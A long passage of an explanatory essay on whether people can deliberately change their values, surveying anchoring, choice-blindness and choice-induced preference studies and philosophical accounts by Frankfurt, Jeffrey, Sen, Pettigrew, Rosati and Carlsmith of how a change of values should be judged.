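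Few of the studies were well designed, and they can't prove that no one has ever changed in this way. But they count against the idea that a desire will change if a person wants it to badly enough. Many of these people had a second-order volition as strong as any in the philosophical examples, backed by a fundamental value, and they worked at it for years. But they had no way to affect the attraction itself, whereas a heavy drinker now has at least one way to affect the desire to drink.

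Attractions sometimes shift over a lifetime. The psychologist Lisa Diamond followed a group of women who were not exclusively heterosexual for ten years. Many of their attractions and the labels they gave themselves changed, generally without their trying to change them. So a desire can change even if a person can't change it deliberately. For someone like Larry, it is usually better to examine the wish to change, because an argument may remove that wish even when no treatment could remove the desire.

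### How to test for a change in final ends

The evidence for deliberate change is strongest for appetites and traits. Placebo-controlled trials show that people can choose to do something that weakens a craving, at least while they keep doing it. Trials with waiting lists show that people can change a trait in the direction they want and maintain the change for some months. People's ratings of their values drift over the years, and a short exercise can shift them for weeks or longer, but there is little evidence that people deliberately shift their own values. Final ends may be even harder to change. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) discusses the suggestion that deeply ingrained "terminal" values, which are close to what philosophers call final ends, are more stable than others.

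None of this research shows that people have deliberately acquired a final end, but it does not show that they can't. Katsafanas set out to enjoy running and came to love it for its own sake. This one case makes deliberate change believable, but it cannot show how often such attempts succeed or whether he would have come to love running anyway.

A trial could recruit people like Jane, who want to love classical music but do not yet, and others who are equally unmoved by it but have no wish to love it. Researchers would randomly assign people from both groups to a year of music classes or a year of classes on another subject, with equally good teachers. If the wish matters, the music classes should increase love of the music more among people who began with the wish. If only the experience of rewarding music matters, both groups should change alike, as both kinds of drinker did on semaglutide.

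Measuring the result would be the difficult part, because asking people to rate music would repeat the weakness of the value questionnaires. A better sign would be whether, several years later, when the teacher had gone and nobody they wanted to impress would know, they still paid for concerts and turned down a substitute they expected to enjoy just as much. The researchers could also ask whether they would accept a large sum to become indifferent to music. Callard's Brad, who only wanted the grade, would take the money. Someone for whom music had become a final end should hesitate, because on Frankfurt's account caring about something includes wanting to go on caring about it.

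Showing that a fundamental value had changed would require a further test, because a person also uses such a value to judge her other aims. If the meat-eater joined a similar trial to care more about animals, the researchers would want to know whether she later turned down a better job with a meat company, and whether she did so without having learned any new facts about farming. A sceptic could still say that nobody signs up to care more about animals unless she already cares about them, and that the year only brought out a value she had when she arrived.

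## Do people find their values or form them in choosing?

The sceptic thinks a year of classes only brought out the meat-eater's existing concern for animals, so on this view she found the value rather than forming it. To have found it, she must have had it before she started looking, and it must have been possible for her to miss it. She formed it if the inquiry, or a choice she made during it, brought it about. The two may feel the same to her, but they differ in what would have happened if she had acted differently. If the concern was already there, she would probably have discovered it some other way. If the classes created it, a year of something else might have left her with a different passion and no sense of having missed anything.

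People can also find out something about the world and form a value in response. Callard thinks music was worth loving before Jane enrolled, but Jane's love of it was new. Watson's early theory likewise requires truths about what is worth doing, but not that a person already cared about those things. Frankfurt's theory does require something in the person to find, since he thought people can be wrong about what they love. So does the reward theory, according to which a desire is an arrangement in the brain that the person may not have noticed. Sartre thought people form their values by choosing, and Chang thinks they do so when their other reasons leave a choice open. Taylor's view is in between, because he thought putting a value into words partly changes it.

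### Preferences that settle with practice

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the American economist Charles Plott defended a version of the view that people find their values. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes Plott's *discovered preference hypothesis* as the claim that people have coherent preferences but do not always act on them at first. Someone at her first auction may get carried away and pay too much for a chair. After enough auctions with her own money at stake, she will bid what a chair is worth to her. In Plott's view, she has learned how to get what she wanted all along.

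Watching people's choices settle makes it difficult to tell whether they are finding their values or forming them, because choices would also settle if the market were changing what people want. Economists have therefore looked at anomalies, including the fact that people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. This gap tends to shrink when people trade repeatedly, and Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, designed an experiment to find out why. Traders' bids moved towards the price that other people had just paid, which should not have happened if they were only discovering their own tastes. This suggests that the market was shaping what people thought the goods were worth to them.

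The second anomaly is *preference reversal*. Suppose one bet gives a 90 per cent chance of £10 and another gives a 10 per cent chance of £80. Many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second, so their choices and their prices cannot both express a settled preference. In a later experiment by Sugden, Loomes and Starmer, repeated markets reduced the gap between buying and selling prices but did not remove preference reversals. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies* (2009) reports that a little market experience did remove them, but that further experience produced the opposite reversal. If practice only uncovers an existing preference, it is hard to see why more practice would make people's choices and prices conflict again.

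Even when valuations do converge, people may be learning a fact. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, asked 316 students for the lowest price they would accept for a bottle of wine, before and after they traded such bottles with one another. The average gap between a student's price and the average price in their trading group fell from €2.06 before trading to €1.64 afterwards. The students might have come to want the wine more or less, or they might have used other people's bids to guess what it cost in the shops.

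The psychologist Daniel Kahneman criticised Plott for assuming that only mistakes, and not rational choices, need explaining. He compared this to explaining optical illusions without explaining accurate sight. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Similarly, if a person's choices become consistent, something must explain the consistency, and it need not be a preference she had from the start.

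### Prices from random numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed one way this could happen. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is effectively random. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one. The table compares the average prices given by students whose digits were in the lowest and highest fifths of the class.

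| | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as students with low numbers. But both groups would pay more for the keyboard than the trackball, and more for the rare wine than the average one. Someone who saw only one group's offers might think these students knew exactly what they wanted.

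In another experiment, the researchers played people an unpleasant noise, asked whether they would hear it again for a certain sum, and then asked for the lowest payment they would accept. People who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the difference between them did not shrink over nine rounds. When other participants bid against one another in an auction, each group converged on a price that looked like a shared judgement but still depended on the arbitrary number its members had first considered.

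Ariely and colleagues concluded that people's first valuation of something is partly arbitrary, and that they then keep later valuations consistent with it. In a further test, some people considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents as payment for listening to three different noises, while others considered the same sums in reverse order. By the third noise both groups had seen the same numbers, but the first number still influenced them more than the latest. Those who started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and those who started with 10 asked for 45.

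Other researchers have found mixed results, with a smaller effect on average. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for gambles, whereas Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, found strong ones for consumer goods. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the number people saw and the price they stated, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment with the six products. A correlation of 0.27 would account for about 7 per cent of the variation in prices.

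The effect may depend on whether people think the number is informative. In the wine experiment, Ioannidis and colleagues set the first price by having students roll a die, so that nobody could mistake it for a hint. Students with high rolls then asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also reviewed earlier studies and found no effect in the few where the number was obviously random. Li and colleagues found a modest effect for random numbers, but they counted social security digits as random. Ioannidis and colleagues did not, because a third of the participants in one experiment had thought the digits were informative.

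If people were looking for hints, they may still have known their own tastes. A student who knows how much she would enjoy a keyboard still has reason to care what it costs elsewhere, since she would not pay $50 for one she could get for $30. This explanation works less well for the noises, because they have no shop price and people had just heard them. In 2014 a team reported that it had failed to replicate the noise experiment, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) had already argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new results were consistent with the old ones.

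The starting number made no difference when people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. They seem to have had a fairly settled view of how unpleasant the noise was, but not of what that was worth in money. The meat-eater may be in a similar position. She can be sure that she cares about pigs, and cares more about her grandmother, even if nothing yet settles how many family dinners she would give up to spare one pig.

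### Defending an opinion one never gave

Moral opinions seem closer to a person's values than prices do. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with twelve moral statements. One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read some of the answers aloud and explain them. As the page turned, a slip of paper came off it and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed with permitting it.

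Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, and 69 per cent of participants let at least one pass. Three raters who did not know the original answers assessed the explanations, and by their judgement 53 per cent of participants clearly argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. Psychologists call the failure to notice such reversals *choice blindness*. Participants were more likely to correct a reversal when their opinion was strong, but they still missed about a third of the reversals when they had marked the end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

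Someone who believes that people find their values can accept all this. If a value is a fact about a person that she can fail to notice, she can also misreport it and defend the false report. The woman who argued for surveillance might later cancel an account because the company had shared her messages with the police, and Frankfurt would give more weight to that than to what she said in the park.

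But a false report can also change the opinion itself. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used a similar trick and asked people for their opinions again later. Many had moved towards the answer they had never given, and the shift was still present a week later. It was larger among people who had also made up arguments for that answer. They would have ended up with a different opinion if they had been shown a different answer, so they formed it while explaining it. A week is a short time, though, and many people see merit in both sides of an issue like surveillance versus privacy, so they can argue sincerely for either.

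### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate some household goods, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. People tended to rate what they had chosen higher than before and what they had rejected lower. Psychologists usually explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something good, which people reduce by deciding that it was not so good after all. For half a century, this looked like strong evidence that choosing forms preferences.

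Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, found a flaw in the design. Ratings are imprecise, and a person's choice gives further information about what she already preferred. Suppose 100 people all rate a lamp and a clock at 5. In fact, half of them like the lamp at 6 and the clock at 4, and the other half like the clock at 6 and the lamp at 4. Their first ratings missed this because of small random errors. Now suppose that each person chooses between the two, that 80 of them pick the one they really prefer and 20 pick the other by mistake, and that nobody's preferences change at all. If the errors in the second ratings average out, the results will be:

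- chosen item: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6
- rejected item: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4

The chosen item seems to have risen by 0.6 and the rejected one to have fallen by 0.6. To measure how much of such a change the choice causes, researchers can have a second group rate everything twice before choosing. In the example, this group would show the same apparent change, even though its choices came too late to affect the ratings. Only a larger change in the first group would be evidence that choosing had an effect.

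*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined the studies that had corrected the flaw and found that choosing does change preferences. One such study, *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), asked people to choose between holiday destinations without seeing which was which, so their earlier preferences could not have guided the choice. They still came to like the destination they had picked more than before, but not when a computer picked for them. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which this kind of change was still there three years later.

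The blind choices rule out an explanation that Plott might otherwise give. A person who compares two holidays carefully may notice things she had overlooked, and so rate them more accurately afterwards, but she cannot learn anything about Greece by choosing it blind. The effect does not seem to be universal, however. *Does choice change preferences* (2023) reports a large experiment with gambles for real money, which found no sign that people later favoured options just because they had once picked them. Choosing may affect preferences more for things like holidays, which leave room for the imagination, than for gambles whose odds and prizes are known.

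The nearest equivalent for values is a choice like the one between law and philosophy. These experiments suggest that a student who picks philosophy when neither career is better may come to care about it more, partly because she picked it. They do not show that a student who was indifferent to both careers could come to love one just by choosing it.

### The true self

People who change their values often say that they have discovered who they really are. Kahneman took such feelings seriously in a 2015 discussion with Sugden. He thought that most people see their true self in what they choose when they are calm and have time to reflect, and that many people's true selves save more money and eat fewer sweets than they do. In one of his examples, people are less willing to buy a theatre ticket if they have just lost one than if they have lost the same amount of cash. Kahneman had noticed that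 people who considered the lost ticket first often changed their answer from not buying to buying, while those who considered the lost cash first said they would buy in both cases. He concluded that people saw their answer about the cash as more truly their own.

He admitted that this does not always work. People choosing between two responses to an epidemic prefer the safe one when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the risky one when the same outcomes are described as deaths. When they learn that they have contradicted themselves, neither answer feels truer to them. Kahneman thought that in such cases there is no true preference to appeal to. Sugden doubted that people have a true self at all, and suspected that their views about which self is the true one also depend on the situation.

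In experiments published in 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to see someone's true self in whatever part of him they think is good, which suggests another explanation for these feelings. One case described a Christian man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Liberals were more inclined to see his true self in the attraction, and conservatives in the belief. So people do not consistently identify the true self with either reflection or impulse. Kahneman's examples fit this pattern, since most people approve of saving money and eating fewer sweets.

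Readers may side with the wish of Frankfurt's unwilling addict because they approve of it, as with Knobe's heroin user Sandra. We can test this by reversing the values, with a loan shark who keeps letting poor families off their debts because he cannot bear to see them cry, but despises himself for it and wishes he could stop. His desires have the same structure as the addict's, so Frankfurt's theory implies that he is the helpless victim of an alien force, but many people would say that his pity was the best and truest thing about him.

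The experiments cannot show that Frankfurt was wrong, because the loan shark has taken a side in his own conflict, whatever his neighbours think of it. They also do not show that nobody has a true self. If Wolf is right that the ability to see what is good is especially important to responsibility, people could have a good reason to look for a person's better side, and liberals and conservatives might just disagree about which side that is.

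The results do mean that feeling you have discovered a value in yourself is poor evidence that it was already there. If the meat-eater becomes more compassionate, she may feel that she was compassionate all along. She might feel this even if the compassion were entirely new, because she approves of it. If she had become more callous instead, she would be more likely to say that life had changed her.

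### From prices to fundamental values

Few people have any reason to work out in advance what a minute of unpleasant noise is worth to them, but a person uses a fundamental value to judge her other aims. If someone changed the meat-eater's concern for animals as easily as a starting number changes a price, the meat-eater would also have to see her shopping, her friends and her past differently, and she would have many chances to notice that something was wrong. Even in the noise experiments, the starting number did not affect how people ranked the noise against a missed bus. The studies that followed people for years also found that their value priorities were fairly stable.

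But that stability does not prove that people found their values. The buyers and sellers in the experiments were also consistent, though their starting point came from a random number. A person's values could start by chance in a similar way. A young man joins a housing charity because it was the first to reply to his application. He learns to notice damp walls and bad landlords, makes friends who care about them, and thirty years later cannot imagine having cared more about anything else. His devotion is real and everything he has done since fits it, but if a wildlife trust had replied first, he might have led an equally consistent life working for wildlife.

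The evidence best supports a mixed answer. People probably discover some of what they care about. For example, someone who thinks she is over a former partner may hear that he is ill and find that she is frightened for him. There is less reason to think that people discover how much each of their values should count against the others, because the experiments show the most arbitrariness in how people weigh them. Chang also thinks people have room to commit themselves when weighing their values. But this conclusion extends results about noises and holidays to much larger matters, and nobody has tested it directly.

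A direct test would need evidence of people's values before they chose, and a choice that those values did not determine. Researchers could recruit young people who want to give several years to a cause but are torn between two, such as housing and wildlife. Over some months, they would record what each person read about, gave money to and got upset by, rather than rely on what people said they valued. A coin toss would then decide which cause each person worked for first, though they could switch later. If people find their values, those assigned against their earlier inclinations should gradually drift back to the cause they had favored. If people form their values in choosing, most of this group should stay with their assigned cause and be just as devoted as the others, so two volunteers who began with the same inclinations might each come to prefer a different cause.

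## By which values should a change of values be judged?

Suppose the meat-eater's grandmother offers her the family restaurant. People often take on values that suit their work, so the meat-eater expects that after a few years in the kitchen she would care more about the recipes and less about pigs. That change would be a kind of corruption by her current values, but it might look like growing up by the values she would have then. If she wants to judge it by a standard independent of both outlooks, she has to explain where that standard comes from.

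### Ranking one's own preferences

A smoker who prefers smoking, but would prefer to prefer abstaining, can seem to contradict himself. Jeffrey showed that he need not in "Preference among Preferences" (1974), which he revised for the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). In Jeffrey's theory people rank prospects, which are ways things might turn out. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" describes one way things might be, so it can have a place in the ranking like anything else. With *S* for smoking, *A* for abstaining and > for "is preferred to", the smoker's two preferences are:

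*S* > *A*

(*A* > *S*) > (*S* > *A*)

In the first line he compares two things he might do tonight, and in the second he compares two ways he might be. He would contradict himself only if he also preferred abstaining, but he has said only that he would like to prefer it.

Here is one ranking that gives him both preferences, with invented scores:

| Prospect | Score |
|---|---|
| He abstains and prefers abstaining | 10 |
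| He smokes and prefers smoking | 6 |
| He abstains but prefers smoking | 2 |
| He smokes but prefers abstaining | 0 |

A smoker knows that he prefers smoking. Given that preference, smoking tonight is worth 6 to him and abstaining is worth 2, so he smokes. But if he expects to act on whichever preference he has, preferring to abstain is worth 10 to him and preferring to smoke is worth only 6. He would therefore take a pill that changed his preference, even though he will not skip a cigarette.

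People rank other people's preferences too. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) describes a husband who asks his wife why she didn't just tell him to do the dishes. She answers that he should want to do them. The dishes would be clean either way, but she also cares about what his choice reveals.

Some critics doubt that a rational person could have the smoker's preferences. If his preference for smoking takes everything into account, his reasons for wanting to be rid of it, such as his health, should already have counted against smoking. The objection does not apply to the table, where abstaining is miserable for as long as he still wants to smoke. The table therefore fits a smoker who dreads the struggle better than it fits Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who is willing to struggle but loses.

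Wishes about wishes also have no special authority in the table. They are ranked with everything else, roughly as Watson thought they should be. This seems right, though incomplete. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, likewise hold that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

The economist Amartya Sen made a related proposal in "Rational Fools" (1977). Economists usually gave each person a single ordering of the options to represent her interests, her choices and her view of what ought to happen. Sen thought only a fool would have preferences with so little structure, and suggested ranking whole orderings. Stew, lentils and salad can be ordered in six ways (leaving out ties), and the meat-eater can say which ordering she would most like to have. One of Sen's examples was the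 wish to like vegetarian food more. Jeffrey's smoker wants to reverse one preference, whereas Sen's method can also represent partial progress. The meat-eater may never come to like lentils best, but an ordering that puts stew second could still rank above the one she has.

Changing one preference can also force a person to change others. Suppose she prefers stew to lentils and lentils to salad, but then comes to prefer salad to stew. If she keeps both old preferences, her preferences become circular. She can keep her preference for stew over lentils, which puts salad first and lentils last, or her preference for lentils over salad, which puts lentils first and stew last. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, develop Sen's suggestion by using a ranking of the comparisons themselves to determine which one she keeps. But they stipulate that she must accept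 the new preference. She can use their method to make a required change coherently, but not to determine what has the authority to require it.

### Judging by the old values or the new

The simplest answer is that a person should judge by her present values, because they are the only ones she has. Strohmaier and Messerli report in *Preference Change* that the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs sees no special difficulty here. In his view, she should do whatever is best by her current beliefs and preferences, even if that prevents her later self from getting what she wants.

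Two cases in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) show where Isaacs's answer works and where it becomes uncomfortable. For an extra £50 this month, Erik's pension scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it then. Isaacs's answer need not imply that he should pay, because Erik presumably wants trips he will enjoy at the time, so his current values already give weight to his future tastes. In the second case, Fernando can bind himself to giving a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires, although he knows that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. He and his older self disagree about what the money is for, rather than about what he will enjoy, and it is not obvious that the younger self should prevail just because he chooses first.

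Present values may not give a single answer either. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything and regards joking as a waste of time, but he would like to value seriousness slightly less. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he admires, he will probably become more like her. His seriousness gives him a reason not to spend that time with her, and his wish to be less serious gives him a reason to do so. Both are among his present values, so he cannot decide by following them unless he knows which should take priority.

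Whether a person will be glad of a change afterwards is not a reliable test of whether she should make it. In an example of Pettigrew's, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, and if she waits three months there will be no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love the child and be glad she had that child rather than the one she would have conceived later. She should obviously still wait. A loving parent would be glad of whichever child she had, so her gladness is no evidence that she chose well.

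Sometimes no choice would leave the later self satisfied. Cheragh has been planning a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had written it. So she can't decide by asking which choice she will later approve of.

### Weighing one self against another

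Pettigrew spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood, a standard example of a transformative experience, might change what he valued. He proposes to think of himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values, and to choose by a weighted average of how good each option is for each self.

The calculation for the restaurant is short if we ignore her past selves and assume that she knows how she would change. If she turns it down, she keeps her values, and her life scores 6 by them. If she accepts, her new life scores 4 by her present values and 9 by the values she will have acquired. Let *w* be the weight she gives her present self, so that her later self gets 1 − *w*:

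declining: 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6

accepting: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

She should accept only if 9 − 5*w* is more than 6, so *w* must be below 0.6. If she weighs both selves equally, the restaurant scores 6.5 and she should take it. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.8, it scores 5 and she should not.

The threshold depends heavily on how well the new life would suit the new values. Pettigrew's Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which suits her current values, and the police, which would teach her to value conformity. He supposes that police work would fit her new values only very slightly better than conservation fits her present ones. If we replace the 9 with 6.5, changing scores 6.5 − 2.5*w* and is the better choice only if *w* is below 0.2, which means Aneri would have to give far more weight to the values she might come to have than to those she has now.

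The judgment therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight each self gets. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few strict limits on these weights, but he is sympathetic to giving a self more weight the more closely memories, beliefs and values connect it to the present self. A past self may also have a claim on a person who still benefits from its sacrifices.

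Giving less weight to less similar selves would partly protect the meat-eater from a change that made her unrecognisable. But similarity is measured against her present self, so her present values influence the result twice, through her own scores and through the weights given to her other selves' scores. This weighting also treats good and bad changes alike. A slave owner who would become an abolitionist if he read a certain book would have to discount the abolitionist for being so unlike him. Pettigrew can allow moral considerations to affect the weights, but Strohmaier and Messerli hesitate over this, because it takes the theory well beyond advice on how to get what one wants.

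A very enthusiastic later self can also determine the result. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Anne, who would now rather travel than settle down with a child. She gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.3. Her past and future selves each rate settling at 2 and travelling at 1, while her present self rates settling at 1 and travelling at 2. Travelling wins by 1.6 to 1.4. They then split the future weight between two selves she might become, one of whom rates settling at 5. Settling now scores 1.85 and wins, although Anne's present preferences haven't changed.

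That may be reasonable for parenthood. But suppose a recruit rates his present life at 6 and life in a cult at 0, and would rate the cult life at 100 once he had joined. By the same formula, he should join unless he gives his present self a weight of at least 0.94. Most people would say the convert's rapture is part of what is wrong with the cult and should not count in its favour. One response is that the convert's 100 means nothing on the recruit's scale.

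### Whether the two selves share a scale

A person's preference scores represent which outcomes she prefers and how the gaps between them compare, but the zero and the size of the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and both figures are correct.

This matters when we add up the scores of two selves. Suppose we lower all of the later restaurant owner's scores by 4, so that her 9 becomes a 5. Her preferences are the same, but accepting the restaurant now scores 4*w* + 5(1 − *w*), or 5 − *w*, which is below 6 whatever the weight. A change of notation has turned a reasonable choice into a bad one. The calculation makes sense only if a point stands for the same amount of something for both selves.

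Isaacs objects on these grounds to averaging different people's scores, and the objection also applies to different selves. Pettigrew replies that comparing selves is easier than comparing people, since his future self will know far more about his present mind than he knows about anyone else's. This is a fair point, but memory is poorly suited to such comparisons. Strohmaier and Messerli observe that a mother may remember that childbirth hurt but not how the pain felt, and people are also unreliable about how much they valued things in the past. The meat-eater has the further problem of having to make the comparison in advance.

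One way philosophers have proposed to construct a common scale is the *zero-one rule*, which sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. This would keep the convert from outweighing the recruit simply by scoring outcomes higher, since neither could score anything above 1. But some changes make a person care more, or less, about everything. A man recovering from depression may rank his options as he did when he was ill but feel far more strongly about them. The rule would give him the same scores before and after, which would leave out most of what he gained.

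Alternatively, she could look for values that the change would leave alone. If running the restaurant would not affect how much she minds a broken leg, she can ask how large a risk of one each self would accept for the sake of the recipes or the pigs, and use the answers to put both selves' preferences on a common scale. This seems the most promising method for modest changes. It is less useful for the changes that trouble people most, because the more of her values a change would alter, the fewer she can use for comparison. She also needs some grounds for thinking that the broken leg would matter equally to both selves, not just that both would rank it in the same place.

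### What a fully informed self would want

Averaging treats both selves as equally competent judges. If one of them is ignorant or confused, it would be better to correct her mistakes than to average her values with the other's. Lewis's theory of value appealed to ideal conditions for this reason, and Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full information and were thinking clearly. Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach, who longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

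Connie Rosati criticised such theories in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). In a review of the same title, Norlin (1995) calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor", who fully understands, both intellectually and imaginatively, the various ways the person's life might go. Lonnie's adviser needs only some medical knowledge, but the meat-eater's would have to know what it is like to live each of the lives open to her.

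Rosati argued that no single adviser could do this, because how a life feels depends partly on the character of the person living it. To appreciate one life, the adviser would have to find the smell of roasting pork repellent, as some lifelong vegetarians do. To appreciate another, she would need the same smell to bring back her whole childhood. Nobody can respond in both ways at once. If she lived the lives one after the other, her memories of the first would affect how she experienced the second, so her verdict might depend on the order. If she forgot each life before she began the next, she could not compare them.

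A defender could say that the adviser needs only a rough idea of each life. People give each other useful advice about marriage and emigration on that basis. But a rough idea is less than full information, and someone would have to decide which details the adviser could do without.

Rosati also doubted that the adviser's opinion would have authority over the person she advised. One reason, as Beaulieu explains in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, is that these theories start from whatever motivates a person now, which may conflict with that person's ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers by counting the ideals among the person's motives. The adviser would then consider the meat-eater's wish to be compassionate as well as her appetite. This answer is sensible, but it leaves open what the adviser should do if learning everything about both lives would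 change the ideals themselves.

### Choosing among advisers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this difficulty in "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021). He had been inclined to think that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of him would value, but there are many ways to idealise someone. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his ideal self has read everything, that self is an egoist. The altruist may object that the book would brainwash him, but after reading it he would say it had given him an insight, and on this theory there is no further fact about value to show which description is right.

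Full information would also make the ideal self very different from the actual one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. When asked whether the patterns are conscious, this being says that the closest short answer is no, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would become this being if he learned enough, but he can reasonably wonder whether it has understood something precious or its values have just gone wrong.

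He considers three ways to pick out the right idealisation. The first is to find one that is correct whatever the person cares about. Full information is the best candidate, since it removes mistakes like Lonnie's, but it doesn't determine how people should weigh the things they care about once they know all the facts. If he adds that the ideal self must be calm, empathetic or consistent, he is relying on a view about which traits are worth having. Franklin and colleagues similarly point out that most definitions of idealised preferences require calm reflection and plenty of time, that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and that the choice between these conditions is itself a preference about preferences.

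A person could instead use the idealisation he favours now. But he may be torn about that too, and relying on it would make his present opinion about how to reflect the one opinion that reflection could never correct. The last possibility is to use whichever idealisation his ideal self would favour. That is circular and rules out very little, because a man brainwashed into egoism might well approve of the brainwashing.

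The regress of authority recurs here. The meat-eater wanted to know whether her wish to stop wanting meat should prevail over her appetite, and under the theory she should ask an ideal adviser. She now has several possible advisers. If she picks one by her present values, she treats those values as authoritative without any adviser's endorsement. If she lets another adviser pick, she needs a reason to trust that one. Carlsmith describes facing the same problem himself. Told that his values are whatever ten copies of him would conclude after a thousand years of thought, he asks why it should not be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

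The advisers might agree, and Carlsmith allows that this could rescue much of the theory. If nearly every way of informing and calming the meat-eater left her objecting to cruelty, she would have good reason to trust the objection without settling which adviser was best. She has less reason to expect agreement on how much a family tradition should count against that objection, since people who know the same facts often weigh such things differently. She would also have to use her present values to exclude the advisers that a cult or a blow to the head might produce.

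So she has to judge by the values she has, though she need not use all of them at once and can question any of them. The forum post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who warns that a crew rebuilding its boat at sea may be standing on a rotten plank, and that Frankfurt's account doesn't guarantee that higher-order desires are sound.

Before she decides about the restaurant, she can examine how her values would change. Franklin and colleagues point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as about the result. As with giving up her wish to lose her taste for meat, a change that came from learning more about the animals would deserve more trust than one that came from being too busy to think about them, however highly her later self rated it. This test depends on her belief that it is better to know how the pigs live than not to know.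 Her later self might no longer believe that, and no adviser could settle their disagreement without first taking a side.
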